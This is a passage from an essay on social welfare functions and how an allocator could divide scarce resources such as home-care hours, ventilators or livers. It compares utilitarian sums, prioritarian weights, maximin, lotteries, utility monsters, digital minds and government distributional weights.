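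For example, suppose the planner maximizes two-thirds of average welfare plus one-third of the lowest. While Ben is worse off than Ana, a unit of his welfare counts twice as much as a unit of hers. Once he is better off, it counts half as much. An observer can find the point at which the planner regards them as equally well off by looking for where this rate drops from 2 to 1/2. The observer can also check which scale the planner uses for Ben's welfare. Doubling Ben's numbers would change the rates to 1 and 1/4, which don't fit this rule, so the planner must be using the original scale.

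A pure sum has no such jump, so a large weight on someone's welfare can't be told apart from a large unit for measuring it. Mononen therefore calls utilitarianism a knife-edge case, the one exception among these mixtures of average and lowest welfare. His method could help an auditor find out what an allocator's designers assumed about how people's welfare compares, provided the allocator's choices fit the rule. It wouldn't show whether those assumptions are true, because an allocator can consistently treat two people as equally well off when they aren't.

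### Lotteries for machine-learning allocations

Hospitals and employers often use a model to score candidates and then give the scarce places to those with the highest scores. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) revive Diamond's point, arguing that fairness often requires a lottery instead. They rely on Broome's account of fairness, in which people can have claims to a good, based for instance on need or desert, and a claim still counts when someone else's is slightly stronger. A weighted lottery gives stronger claims a better chance while still giving weaker ones some chance.

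Jain and colleagues add two reasons to randomize that don't depend on Broome's argument. First, predictions are uncertain, and equally accurate models often give different predictions for the same person. Second, mistakes can accumulate across decision-makers. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, so an applicant whom one model scores too low may be rejected everywhere. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, they found that randomizing among borderline candidates could reduce the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20%, while lowering expected utility by about 2%.

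Another test of lotteries used records of 78,294 job seekers in Switzerland who had received no assistance, 44% of whom stayed unemployed for at least a year. The aim was to pick the quarter most likely to do so. When the places went to the people with the highest scores, 63.3% of those picked stayed unemployed that long. Giving half the places to the top scorers and raffling the rest among people near the cutoff lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points. A third method retrained the model 11 times, gave places to people whom every version picked, and held a lottery among those whom only some versions picked. With one type of model, this method randomized 32% of the places and lowered the share by 0.2 points. These losses are small, but the share measures only whether the program reaches people who would otherwise stay unemployed for long, not how much it helps them.

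The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome's lotteries because a patient who would lose a finger without a medicine could win it over one who would die without it, which would be grossly unfair. Jain and colleagues accept this and would hold lotteries only among claims that are close. But their kidney examples show that a lottery can lose as many lives when the claims are close as when they are far apart. Suppose two patients would survive with probabilities of 51% and 49% if they got the kidney, and would die without it. A lottery weighted by those chances saves 0.5002 lives on average, against 0.51 for choosing the first patient outright. If the chances are 99% and 1%, the figures are 0.9802 and 0.99. Both lotteries lose about one life per hundred kidneys, so a utilitarian should object to them equally, though I suspect most people don't.

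Jain and colleagues give utilitarians two answers. The first is to count satisfied claims as part of the total, which resembles the earlier reply to Diamond and has the same weakness. The second is that the lost utility may not be real, because the predictions are so uncertain. But if the scores are right on average, choosing the highest still does best on average, however noisy they are, and in the Swiss data the lottery based on retraining did slightly worse with all three types of model. A better argument for utilitarians is that a first job offer or training course probably helps a person more than a fourth, so spreading places around can raise the total when several decision-makers rely on similar scores.

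Lotteries are for things that can't be divided. Tossing a coin for all 100 hours would give Ana an average welfare of 50 and Ben 25, while 50 hours each would give them 70.7 and 35.4. Jain and colleagues also rule out lotteries in criminal trials, where each defendant's case should be judged on its own.

### Running a sum at scale

Maximising a sum is practical because it breaks a large problem into small ones. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) describe a planner who maximises expected total utility when only a fixed share of people can be served. If the goal is to reach people at risk of long-term unemployment, the best rule is to rank job seekers by estimated risk and help everyone above a cutoff. The planner doesn't have to compare the enormous number of possible groups of recipients.

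The same applies to hours of care. At the 80/20 split, one more hour would add about 0.56 units of welfare for either client. The allocator can therefore consider each client separately, adding hours until the next hour would add less than 0.56 units. If Cara joins with the same formula as Ana, the cutoff rises to 0.75 and the three get about 44, 11 and 44 hours. The agency can also use the cutoff to estimate what it would gain from a larger budget.

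Total welfare is also easy to calculate under uncertainty, because the expected total is the sum of each person's expected welfare. Even if a flu outbreak might harm many clients at once, the allocator needs only each client's average welfare. To maximize the expected welfare of the worst-off client, the allocator would also need the probability that bad outcomes coincide. Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it into a sum with one term per client, but a client's average gain isn't enough to calculate the expected value of their term.

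A single total also makes trade-offs explicit. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the welfare gained from serving more people with the gain from predicting need more accurately, and weigh both against their costs. If spending another $10,000 on care would add 40 units of welfare and spending it on better assessments would add 25, the agency should buy the care. They build on earlier theoretical work, which found that when a program can serve only a few people, expanding it is usually worth far more than improving its predictions.

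All of this requires unit comparisons for everyone. An agency with 10,000 clients needs to know how each one's gains compare with those of a reference client, which means 9,999 ratios. The forum post *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes the information demands of Harsanyi's theory as very high and perhaps impossible to meet, since it requires probabilities as well as precise comparisons of welfare. Agencies avoid this by giving everyone in a category the same ratio, or by counting each person they reach as 1. Either shortcut can be badly wrong for a whole group. If the agency sets disabled clients' conversion rate at 0.4 of Ana's when it is really 0.5, Ben and everyone like him get 14 hours instead of 20.

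Clients gain by exaggerating how much they benefit, so an agency that maximizes total welfare can't rely on asking them. A client who convincingly posed as Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets far more welfare from resources than anyone else, would get nearly everything. The agency therefore has to estimate conversion rates from evidence that clients can't easily change, and defend those estimates to the people who get fewer hours because of them.

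## Utility monsters, and people who gain little from what they receive

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, beings who gain far more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. A client might only pose as such a being, but if one really existed, maximizing total welfare would seem to require sacrificing everybody to it. Nozick thought this discredited utilitarianism. Essential Scholars (2022) explains that he was defending rights, which limit what anyone may do to a person for the sake of a larger total.

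Dividing home care mostly doesn't raise questions of rights, because nobody owns the hours yet. The remaining objection is that it seems absurd that one individual's interests could outweigh everybody else's. Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, regards this objection as special to Nozick's case.

### Max and Nell

Suppose Max joins Ana and Ben, and his welfare from h hours is 1000√h, so any amount of care gives him 100 times as much welfare as it would give Ana. Or suppose the newcomer is Nell, whose welfare is only 0.1√h. The table shows how three rules divide the 100 hours in each case.

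| Rule | Hours (Ana, Ben, Max) | Hours (Ana, Ben, Nell) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.01, 0.0025, 99.99 | 80, 20, 0.008 |
| Nash product | 33.3 each | 33.3 each |
| Equal welfare | 20, 80, 0.002 | 0.01, 0.04, 99.95 |

When Max arrives, the utilitarian sum leaves Ana with 36 seconds of care and Ben with 9. Equal welfare gives Max only the few seconds he needs to be as well off as the others, but it gives Nell almost all the hours. Compared with an equal split, Ana's welfare falls from 57.7 to 1 and Ben's from 28.9 to 1, to raise Nell's from 0.6 to 1.

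Maximizing the sum of welfare can therefore give too much to people who convert resources into welfare very efficiently, and strict equality of welfare can give too much to people who convert them very inefficiently. The Nash product avoids both problems here because it ignores conversion rates. But for the same reason, it gives Nell 33 hours that bring her only 0.6 units of welfare, when the same hours would bring Ana and Ben about 19 units if they shared them equally.

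### Sen's objections

Sen (1979) criticized both rules in *Equality of What?*. His example against maximizing the sum is almost the same as that of Ana and Ben. A disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does, so the utilitarian gives the disabled person less income. That person is then worse off both because they get less utility from the same income and because they receive less income. Ben's welfare is half of Ana's when they have equal hours, but a quarter of hers after the utilitarian moves 30 of his hours to her.

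Sen limited his objection to people who are both worse off than others and gain less from extra help. Someone can be worse off and still gain more. If Ben's welfare were 15√h − 80, he would be worse off than Ana under an equal split, but maximizing total welfare would give him 69 of the 100 hours. The objection also doesn't assume that the worse-off person must always take priority. Anyone who gives being worse off some weight of its own, however small, has already rejected maximizing total welfare.

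A utilitarian could avoid this objection by scaling the numbers to reflect moral importance, so that an hour for Ben counts as a large gain because he is disabled. Sen replied that the numbers would then no longer measure how much Ben benefits from the hour. This seems right, and it matters for an allocator because if its designer raises Ben's conversion rate to get an acceptable split without disclosing it, nobody reading the records can tell the measurement from the moral judgement.

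Sen objected that leximin ignores how much people gain or lose. It ranks a society with welfare levels of 3 and 2 above one with 4 and 1, and also above one with 10 and 1. Equalizing welfare also gives more to people with expensive tastes, and it can fail disabled people. Suppose Ben is so cheerful that he is as well off as Ana despite his disability. He then has no claim to extra hours of help, although he still can't wash or dress without it. Sen concluded that we can't judge what people need from their welfare alone.

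### Whether Max is possible

Derek Parfit replied to Nozick in 1984 that nobody can imagine the utility monster's life. To outweigh the rest of humanity, that life would have to be millions of times more worth living than the best life we know. Parfit compared the gap between the monster's life and ours to the gap between our lives and those of barely conscious creatures such as oysters (quoted in Barta 2021, *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*). He thought this cast doubt on the force of the example.

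The reply works less well for a small allocation. Max has to outweigh only two people, and a conversion rate 100 times Ana's is enough because the hours go up with the square of the rate. At ten times Ana's rate, he would still get 99% of the hours.

Parfit also thought that large numbers of people could have the same effect as the monster, without requiring anything we can't imagine. If 10,000 newcomers who all have Ana's formula replace Max, the sum rule gives them 99.99% of the hours between them, the same share he got, and again leaves Ana with 36 seconds and Ben with 9. But in this case the other rules give nearly the same result, with at least 99.95% going to the newcomers. Few people would find that monstrous, since each newcomer gets no more than Ana and the shortage comes from the agency having too little care for 10,002 clients.

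In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa doubts that large numbers are easier to imagine than enormous welfare. Stroppa argues that the objection only requires us to understand the claim that no amount would be enough, which we can do in either case. Stroppa's own version compares whole populations. Many theories imply that, for any number of people with excellent lives, a world containing just one sufficiently happy individual would be better. Nobody in that world suffers inequality or loses anything to the monster, so neither inequality nor loss can explain why the conclusion is hard to believe.

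### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns don't stop Max from getting a much larger share than the others, because his gains shrink at the same rate as theirs. But if care did nothing for him after the first 10 hours, maximizing total welfare would give him only those 10, with 72 of the rest going to Ana and 18 to Ben.

Barta sorts utility monsters by how their gains diminish, and one type looks ordinary. Consider a client whose welfare rises by exactly 1 unit with each hour, no matter how many he already has. He gains less from 25 hours than Ana does (25 units against 50). But a system that maximizes total welfare stops giving Ana and Ben hours once their next hour would add less than 1 unit, which happens at 25 hours for Ana and about 6 for Ben. The steady client gets the other 69 of the 100 hours. If the budget grew to 1,000 hours, he would get all 900 of the additional ones.

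Barta finds it acceptable for some people to get more than others when everyone's needs can eventually be met, as when a tall person needs more food. The troublesome utility monsters are those that can never have enough. Barta first rules them out because nobody can have a duty to supply infinite resources, but then admits that a monster could instead claim everything available. The argument therefore doesn't stop a monster from claiming all 100 of an agency's hours.

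### Accepting the conclusion

Chappell suspects that we can't imagine Max because there is a limit to how good one life can be. Most people would be foolish to give up 50 more good years for a gamble with equal chances of 100 more good years and immediate death, which suggests that the second 50 years add less than the first. Suffering seems to have no such limit, so Chappell imagines a monster that cannot die and is always in agony. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture.

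Chappell thinks it very plausible that the monster should get all resources that nobody yet owns. Taking what people already have, even if they die as a result, is less obviously right, but Chappell calls it defensible. If so, it is not absurd in general for one individual's interests to outweigh everybody else's.

This is a good answer to the objection about numbers. It is a weaker defense of the sum, because the sum treats a unit of added pleasure for Max the same as a unit of relief for someone in agony, and people react differently to the two cases. Chappell suggests that they do so because of a common belief that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. But that belief allows another kind of utility monster, an idea Chappell credits to the philosopher Theron Pummer. Someone might be so badly off that the slightest relief for them would justify great harm to everyone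 else, and Nell is a mild example of this.

### Limiting one person's claim

Another reply is to limit how much any one individual can count. Stroppa proposes that extra welfare for a person always makes an outcome better, but that the total contribution of that person's welfare approaches a ceiling without reaching it. The combined contribution of many people has no ceiling.

One formula with this property scores a person's welfare w as w/(w + 100), which can approach 1 but never reach it. If the agency maximizes the total of these scores, Ana gets about 53 hours, Ben 40 and Max 7. Max is still far better off than the others, with about 2,700 units of welfare, but his score is already 0.96, so the agency could never add more than 0.04 to it. Raising somebody else from 0 to 4 units would therefore count for more than any further benefit to Max, even a billion units. Stroppa regards this kind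 of drawback as an extreme form of a problem that similar theories already have, and thinks it worth accepting to avoid the utility monster.

A simpler option is for the agency to cap each client at 40 hours. Once Max has his 40, maximizing total welfare would give Ana 48 of the remaining 60 hours and Ben 12, but the cap limits Ana to 40 too, so Ben gets 20. The agency can apply this rule without measuring Max's welfare precisely. But unless someone can grant exceptions, a client who needs 60 hours to stay alive would also get no more than 40.

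### Digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that future engineers could build something like Max. They call a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary", partly because "monster" is an insulting name for someone with great needs. People disagree about whether any current AI system has welfare, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note considerable disagreement even about the criteria.

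They list nine routes. Copying software is quick, so digital minds could outnumber people within a fraction of a human lifetime. They could also need little energy. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware might let a mind live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could also make pleasures more intense or longer lasting. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much. Engineered minds need not have that imbalance.

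Under preference theories of welfare, a mind could be easy to benefit because it wants things that are trivially easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. It is harder to make sense of a mind having stronger preferences than a human, because choices alone don't show whose preferences are stronger. Normalization would mostly prevent this kind of super-beneficiary, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that it might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind.

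A forum post written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that copying increases the number of minds without making any of them more efficient. It also finds hardly any argument that digital minds would have stronger preferences than ours. And a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life on theories that value a balance of different goods. The point about copying is correct, but the problem remains, because Ana's 10,000 newcomers still take nearly all the care even though they are no more efficient than she is.

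### Why other theories are exposed too

Shulman and Bostrom argue that rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to protect people. Many who reject it still believe in equal payments from the state, equal votes and the freedom to reproduce. If digital minds had the same moral status as people and could copy themselves freely, they could become numerous enough to outvote everyone else and exhaust any basic income.

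Suppose a fund of $1 million supports 50 people who need $20,000 each. Then 10,000 digital minds arrive, each needing $100. Equal payments would be about $99.50 each, which would nearly cover a digital mind's needs but leave the people to starve. The forum post argues that fairness does not require equal payments, since many countries pay disability benefits and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. If the fund paid in proportion to need, people and digital minds would all get half of what they need. That is better for the people, but their payments would shrink as the digital minds kept being copied. With a million digital minds, each person would get about $198.

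Some limit on copying therefore seems unavoidable. Shulman and Bostrom think a limit could be fair, because societies would probably also restrict human reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who maximizes total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They estimate that it might be over 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. According to the forum post, they don't explain the 90% figure. They presumably assume that people gain little from wealth beyond a very high standard of living.

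### Group prioritarianism

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a theory that counts only welfare but would still protect humanity. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Replacing the human with them raises both total and average welfare. Giving extra weight to worse-off individuals doesn't prevent the replacement, because the ten new lives still add more than the old one did.

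Hong therefore applies the extra weight to groups. The method adds up the welfare within each group, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root, and adds the results. If digital minds produce 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, humans get about 0.1% of the resources in the best division under a square root. At 10,000 times as much, humans get 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. Under a logarithm, the division is about 50/50. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of function, which Hong does not settle.

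The choice of groups matters just as much. If Ana and Ben count as one group and their 10,000 newcomers as another, using logarithms gives each group 50 hours. Ana gets 40 of them, while each newcomer, who is exactly like her, gets 18 seconds. This split might appeal to people who want to preserve humanity among digital minds, but it would be indefensible if the newcomers were refugees.

Hong answers this objection by saying that only some groups matter morally. Differences between these groups should usually help explain large gaps in welfare, and we decide which groups qualify by consulting our judgements about particular redistributions. This is a reasonable way to develop a philosophical theory, but it gives an allocator's designer little help, because the designer must already know which redistributions are right.

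Hong's theory also seems to imply that dividing a group in two can make a world better. If a group has 1,000 units of welfare, its square root is 31.6. If slight oppression of half its members creates two groups with 500 and 499 units, the square roots add up to 44.7. Hong blocks this by declaring worlds with different groups incomparable, but then creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either, which Hong concedes is unsavory. The theory also makes history relevant to small decisions. Whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to an equally well-off non-Egyptian could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Hong welcomes some of this dependence on history, since reparations are also a response to the past.

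### Exaggerated needs

An ordinary agency is unlikely to meet Max, but any allocator that rewards reported intensity gives its clients a reason to imitate him. Suppose the agency maximizes the sum of reported welfare. If Ana claims that her welfare is 100√h instead of 10√h and Ben tells the truth, she gets all but 15 minutes of the care. The agency can't detect the lie from her choices about her own care. If Ben also multiplies his formula by ten, the split returns to 80/20, but the agency no longer knows how much the care helps either of them.

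An agency that equalizes welfare creates the opposite incentive, because Ana gains by claiming that care does little for her. If she reports her welfare as 2.5√h, a quarter of its true value, she gets 80 hours and Ben gets 20, which is the utilitarian split that the rule was meant to avoid. Under the Nash product, neither lie would change the split, though other kinds of misreporting still can.

The agency could limit the damage by refusing to record any rate above 10√h. Under the sum, Ana is then already at the maximum, and Ben can get at most 50 hours by exaggerating. Rating scales from 1 to 10 have a similar effect, and developers who train AI models on people's ratings also have to deal with exaggeration. But on a scale with a maximum, a client in severe pain gets the same score as one who only claims to be. If the agency responds by discounting every high score, the client who is really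 in pain loses care because others lied.

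## Giving extra weight to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. They reject both the utilitarian sum, which weights equal gains equally, and maximin, because they think a large gain to a better-off person can outweigh a tiny gain to the worst off. Derek Parfit distinguished this view from egalitarianism. If Ana is better off than Ben, an egalitarian objects to the gap between them, and so sees something good in making Ana worse off even if Ben gains nothing. A prioritarian sees nothing good in that, because Ben's priority depends on how badly off he is, not on how he compares with Ana.

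Prioritarians must accept at least the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this principle, an outcome improves when a fixed amount of welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order or affecting anyone else. Welfare levels of 65 and 40 are therefore better than 70 and 35, although both pairs add up to 105.

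The principle applies to fewer decisions than it seems to, because an allocator transfers hours of care, not welfare itself. At the 80/20 split, moving a few minutes of care from Ana to Ben lowers her welfare by almost exactly as much as it raises his, so the principle supports the move. But at 50 hours each, moving another hour to Ben would lower Ana's welfare by twice as much as it raised his, and the principle doesn't determine whether that is worthwhile.

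### From the sum to maximin

Giving extra weight to the worse off requires a number for how much priority they should get. A standard family of rules maximizes the total of u^(1−η)/(1−η) across people, where u is a person's welfare and η (eta), which is zero or more, measures aversion to inequality. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the rule uses the logarithm of u instead. These rules rank outcomes the same way as the power means in Roberts's theorem, with η = 1 − q.

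Under this formula, the value of an extra unit of welfare is proportional to 1/u^η. If Ana is twice as well off as Ben, a unit for him counts 2^η times as much as a unit for her: twice as much at η = 1 and four times as much at η = 2. The best split gives Ana 4^((1−η)/(1+η)) times as many hours as Ben. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 100 hours Max or Nell would get by joining Ana and Ben.

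| η | Hours (Ana, Ben) | Welfare (Ana, Ben) | Max's hours | Nell's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | 80, 20 | 89, 22 | 99.99 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 61, 39 | 78, 31 | 93 | 3 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 50, 50 | 71, 35 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 39, 61 | 62, 39 | 2 | 89 |
| Very large (maximin) | 20, 80 | 45, 45 | 0.002 | 99.95 |

Giving some priority to the worse off reduces the utility monster problem but doesn't eliminate it. At η = 0.5, Max still gets 93 hours, but Ana gets more than four hours instead of 36 seconds.

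Clients gain by exaggerating their benefit when η is below 1, as under the sum, and by understating it when η is above 1, as under equal welfare. At η = 0.5, for example, Ana gets 80 hours instead of 61 if she claims four times her true benefit.

As Roberts's theorem implies, these rules need level comparisons, unit comparisons and a common zero, except at η = 0 and η = 1. Moving the zero changes the split. If the designer decides that a person with no care is still 100 units above zero, and so adds 100 to everyone's welfare, Ana's share at η = 0.5 rises from 61 hours to 73, because her welfare and Ben's are now closer in proportion. The formula also doesn't work for welfare below zero. And when η is 1 or more, if a client's welfare stays at zero whatever the agency does, every split scores minus infinity and the allocator can't rank them.

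### Overruling what everyone would choose

Suppose an operation would leave Ben's welfare at either 81 or 9, with equal chances, for an average of 45. Without it, his welfare will be 40. He understands the odds and wants the operation, and nobody else is affected. An allocator with η = 0.5 would still refuse him, and would refuse a thousand clients who wanted the same operation. In effect, it scores each outcome by the square root of the client's welfare, so the operation scores 6 on average and doing nothing scores 6.3.

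A prioritarian can reply that about 500 of those thousand clients would end up at 9, and that the allocator is protecting them. This reply has some force for the thousand but much less for Ben alone, because the possible gain and the possible loss are both his, and he has decided that the risk is worth taking.

Another reply gives the extra weight to people with low expected welfare instead of people who end up with low welfare. The allocator then compares √45 with √40 and approves the operation. But if it had to choose between leaving Ana and Ben at 40 each and tossing a coin that leaves one at 80 and the other at 10, it would choose the toss, which gives each of them an expected welfare of 45. Whichever way the coin lands, the allocator will rank the result below the equal outcome it rejected, because √80 + √10 is about 12.1 and 2√40 is about 12.6.

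Prioritarians can't avoid both problems, because by Harsanyi's theorem only a weighted sum of welfare avoids both. An agency could reduce the problems by letting Ben decide about his own operation and using η only when one client's gain is another's loss.

### Where η should come from

Critics also object that η is arbitrary, since nothing in prioritarianism picks out a value. Small disagreements about it don't matter much, since raising η from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers Ana's share only from 64 hours to 59. But raising it from 0.5 to 2 changes which client gets more. Prioritarians can point out that utilitarians choose a value too, namely 0. Utilitarians can fairly answer that they have a reason for choosing 0, which is that everyone's gains count equally.

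One way to choose η is to ask people about concrete trade-offs. For example, if Ana is twice as well off as Ben, how many units of welfare may she lose so that he gains one? Someone whose limit is two units has an η of 1.

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) put a question of this kind to a representative sample of 2,068 British adults, whom YouGov surveyed in August 2025. Respondents first rated their satisfaction with their own lives from 0 to 10 and saw how the population had answered. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to help someone move up one point from each level, with the move from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The median answer was 83 for moving from 3 to 4, 69 for moving from 6 to 7 and 49 for moving from 9 to 10. The best-fitting η was 0.48, which would give Ana about 62 hours and Ben 38.

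Weights like these can change a decision. In Layard and Oparina's example, one policy raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another, at the same cost, raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second adds more total satisfaction, but with the public's weights the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000.

The figure of 0.48 includes about a fifth of respondents who said the questions made no sense to them at all. They tended to rate every step as equally important, and their estimated η was −0.10. Among the 27% who said the questions made complete sense, η was 0.61. Estimates also varied with how respondents rated their own lives. η was roughly 0.5 for those who rated their lives at 7 or below and 0.14 for those who rated them at 10.

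The estimate also assumes that satisfaction scores are comparable between people, which is disputed. Layard and Oparina concede that comparability is "surely not perfect", but argue that without a good deal of it, scores would not correlate with people's circumstances and behavior. The correlation is evidence that the scores are informative, but groups could still differ consistently in how they use the scale. The formula also treats a score of 0 as zero welfare, and a different zero point would change η.

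The way researchers ask the question makes an even larger difference. Layard and Oparina compare their results with those of Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a move from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in the direct survey but only about 2 to 13 in the gambles, depending on how the researchers combine the answers. If the same formula fits, the gambles imply an η between about 1.8 and 3.3, and Ana would get only 32 to 40 hours. Choices between gambles may reflect caution about risk as well as concern for the badly off, so the direct question seems the better guide.

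Together, the two studies support rejecting η = 0 more strongly than they support any particular positive value. Layard and Oparina call the choice an ethical question without a scientific answer. It therefore seems right for a publicly accountable body to choose η, after seeing how resources would be split under several values.

### When everyone is worse off

If η, the degree of inequality aversion, is fixed, cutting everyone's welfare by the same proportion in every outcome never changes how the outcomes rank. Hospitals' priorities, however, seem to change when conditions worsen. They often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but in an emergency they prioritize those most likely to survive. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) models this by letting aversion to inequality depend on how well off society is overall.

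A simple switch between rules would not work. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients. The ventilator would raise a strong patient's chance of survival from 50% to 100% and a frail patient's from 10% to 20%. The hospital maximizes average survival in a crisis, which it defines as welfare below 40%, and uses maximin otherwise. If it maximizes the average, it treats the strong patient. The average is then 55%, so the hospital isn't in a crisis and should have used maximin. If it uses maximin, it treats the frail patient. The lowest chance is then 20%, so the hospital is in a crisis and should have maximized the average. An allocator that kept checking which rule applied would alternate between the two patients indefinitely.

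Echenique and colleagues instead score an outcome by a mixture of average and lowest welfare, like the one with γ, but the weight on the lowest, ρ, rises smoothly with the score itself. In their simplest version ρ equals the score, so both equal the average divided by (1 + average − lowest). The table applies this to 100 patients and 60 ventilators. The first two rows use the same survival chances as before.

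| Case | Strong first: survivors, frail patient's chance | Frail first: survivors, frail patient's chance | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 frail patients | 76, 10% | 72, 20% | Frail first |
| 30 frail patients | 68, 10% | 56, 20% | Strong first |
| 10 frail patients, all chances a quarter as high | 19, 2.5% | 18, 5% | Strong first |

A rule with ρ fixed at 0.4 would also switch between the first two rows, because putting frail patients first leads to 12 extra deaths in the second row and only 4 in the first, so a varying ρ isn't needed to explain that change. In the third row, the fixed rule would put frail patients first, but the new model doesn't. A prioritarian should find the model's answer hard to accept, because it gives the frail patients less priority than in the first row even though they are worse off.

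Hospital practice is also weaker evidence for the model than it looks. When supplies are adequate, treating the sickest first may save the most lives, because the other patients can safely wait. A doctor who always wanted to save as many lives as possible might therefore follow both policies.

Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, under which priority for the worst off grows as society gets poorer. They cite the Indonesian government's decision to direct scholarships to the poorest students in response to the 1997 financial crisis. Their axioms allow either rule, so the designer has to decide which suits the service.

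### Bandwidth and public money

Network engineers use the η formula under the name alpha-fairness, with data rates in place of welfare. Suppose two links in a row can each carry 12 megabits per second. One user sends data across both links, and two others use one link each. At η = 0 the user of both links gets nothing, because every megabit she gives up frees one for each of the others. At η = 1 she gets 4 and they get 8 each, at η = 2 she gets about 5 and they get about 7 each, and as η increases further, all three rates approach 6. Data rates are easy to measure and have a natural zero, but the formula gives the same weight to a megabit for a video call as to a megabit for an overnight backup.

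Governments apply a similar formula to income when they weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, lets analysts multiply a group's gains and losses by a weight. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, with incomes adjusted for household size. A group on half the national median has a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median has a weight of about 0.4. If a policy gives the poorer group £100 and costs the richer group £150, the net result is a loss of £50 without weights but a gain of about £185 with them. Analysts must show both results. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the new edition's stronger encouragement to use weights where they are relevant.

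The Green Book justifies these weights by the falling value of extra money as people get richer, so a utilitarian can accept them in full and they are not prioritarian. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* supports weights of this kind in cost-benefit analysis but recommends against giving further weight to people with low welfare. Weights based on income also leave out everything else that makes a person badly off, such as illness, which weights based on equivalent income would include.

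The exponent is also open to dispute. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* sets the same quantity at 1.0 for discounting future benefits, and lists published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. An exponent of 1.0 would make the two weights in the example 2 and 0.5.

The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), written by consultants, examines some further problems with applying the weights. One is that benefits can pass into other markets, as when a better bus service raises rents and landlords collect part of the gain. A technical review of the Department's formulas sets out the utility function behind the weights, which is the η formula with income in place of welfare. With an exponent of 1.3, this function gives a negative number at every income. This doesn't affect the weights, which depend only on how fast utility rises with income,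 but anyone who wanted to add priority for the worse off would first have to choose what level of utility counts as zero.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted similar weights in November 2023, with an exponent of 1.4. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, criticized this as a shift from efficiency to redistribution. The weights do favor redistribution, though counting every dollar equally is also a value judgement. In January 2025 the Trump administration, in *Executive Order 14192* (2025), told the agency to revoke the new guidance and reinstate the OMB (2003) version, which follows an older tradition of adding up dollars without such weights.

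Equitable Growth (2025) argues that many federal agencies could still use weights, since the method for calculating them is well established. Agencies would also need to know who gains and who pays, which they have seldom worked out. *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation* (Cecot and Hahn, 2022) examined 187 cost-benefit analyses that US agencies prepared between October 2003 and January 2021. About a fifth calculated some benefits by group, and about a fifth calculated some costs by group, but only two gave the net benefits for a specific demographic group.

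## Life-years and reported satisfaction as measures of welfare

An agency can favor the worse off only if it can tell who they are. Systems in use rely on a measurable proxy for welfare, such as expected years of life or the answer to a survey question. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that trains a model to predict which students would pass their exit exam only with extra help, and gives the help to those students. One student may need to pass the exam to enter a nursing course while another already has a job that doesn't require it, but the model counts the two passes as equal.

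### Need and benefit

When a liver becomes available, a hospital can compare patients by need, meaning how soon they would die without a transplant, or by benefit, meaning how much longer they would live with one. The two can produce different rankings, just as ranking Ana and Ben by risk or by reduction in risk did. These three patients are invented:

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Gain |
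|---|---|---|---|
| Idris | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Joan | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Kit | 4 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

Idris has the greatest need, but Joan would benefit most. Kit comes first if the hospital looks only at survival after the operation.

In the United States, the main liver-transplant score for adults, MELD, is meant to reflect medical urgency, a form of need. Hospitals can ask a review board for an exception when they think the score misjudges a patient's urgency, according to UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*.

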